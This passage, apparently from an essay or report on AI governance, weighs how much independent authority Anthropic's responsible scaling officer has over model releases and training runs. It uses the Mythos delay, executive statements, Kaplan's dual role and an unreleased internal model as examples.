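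It is much harder to separate the effect of an officer's authority from the executives' own choice. Crediting the officer would require evidence that the executives wanted to continue and he refused, or at least that they changed a plan because they expected him to refuse. There is no such evidence for any of these episodes.

Chief executives tend to describe restraint as the company's choice. When Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, questioned Anthropic's record in October 2026, Dario Amodei listed the delay of Mythos among the things the company had done for safety. The following month, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that control over AI depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back. Both statements could be true even if a responsible scaling officer had argued hard for the delay, since a chief executive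 who accepted that argument could honestly say he was willing.

Kaplan's two jobs make the evidence even harder to interpret. If he told a team to undo three days of training, he might have been acting as RSO because the model was becoming dangerous, or as chief science officer because it was developing habits that would annoy customers, and he may not have considered which. If the RSO had no role in research, an order from that officer to stop a training run would be much clearer evidence that the position had some authority.

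When an RSO vetoes a product, the public may sometimes see only that it never appears. The Next Web reports that Anthropic has no plans to release an internal model, called Model 2, that is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. The company may expect to have a better model soon, or the chief executive may have thought this one too risky. The RSO may also have refused to approve it, and the policy would not have required Anthropic to tell the public about that refusal.
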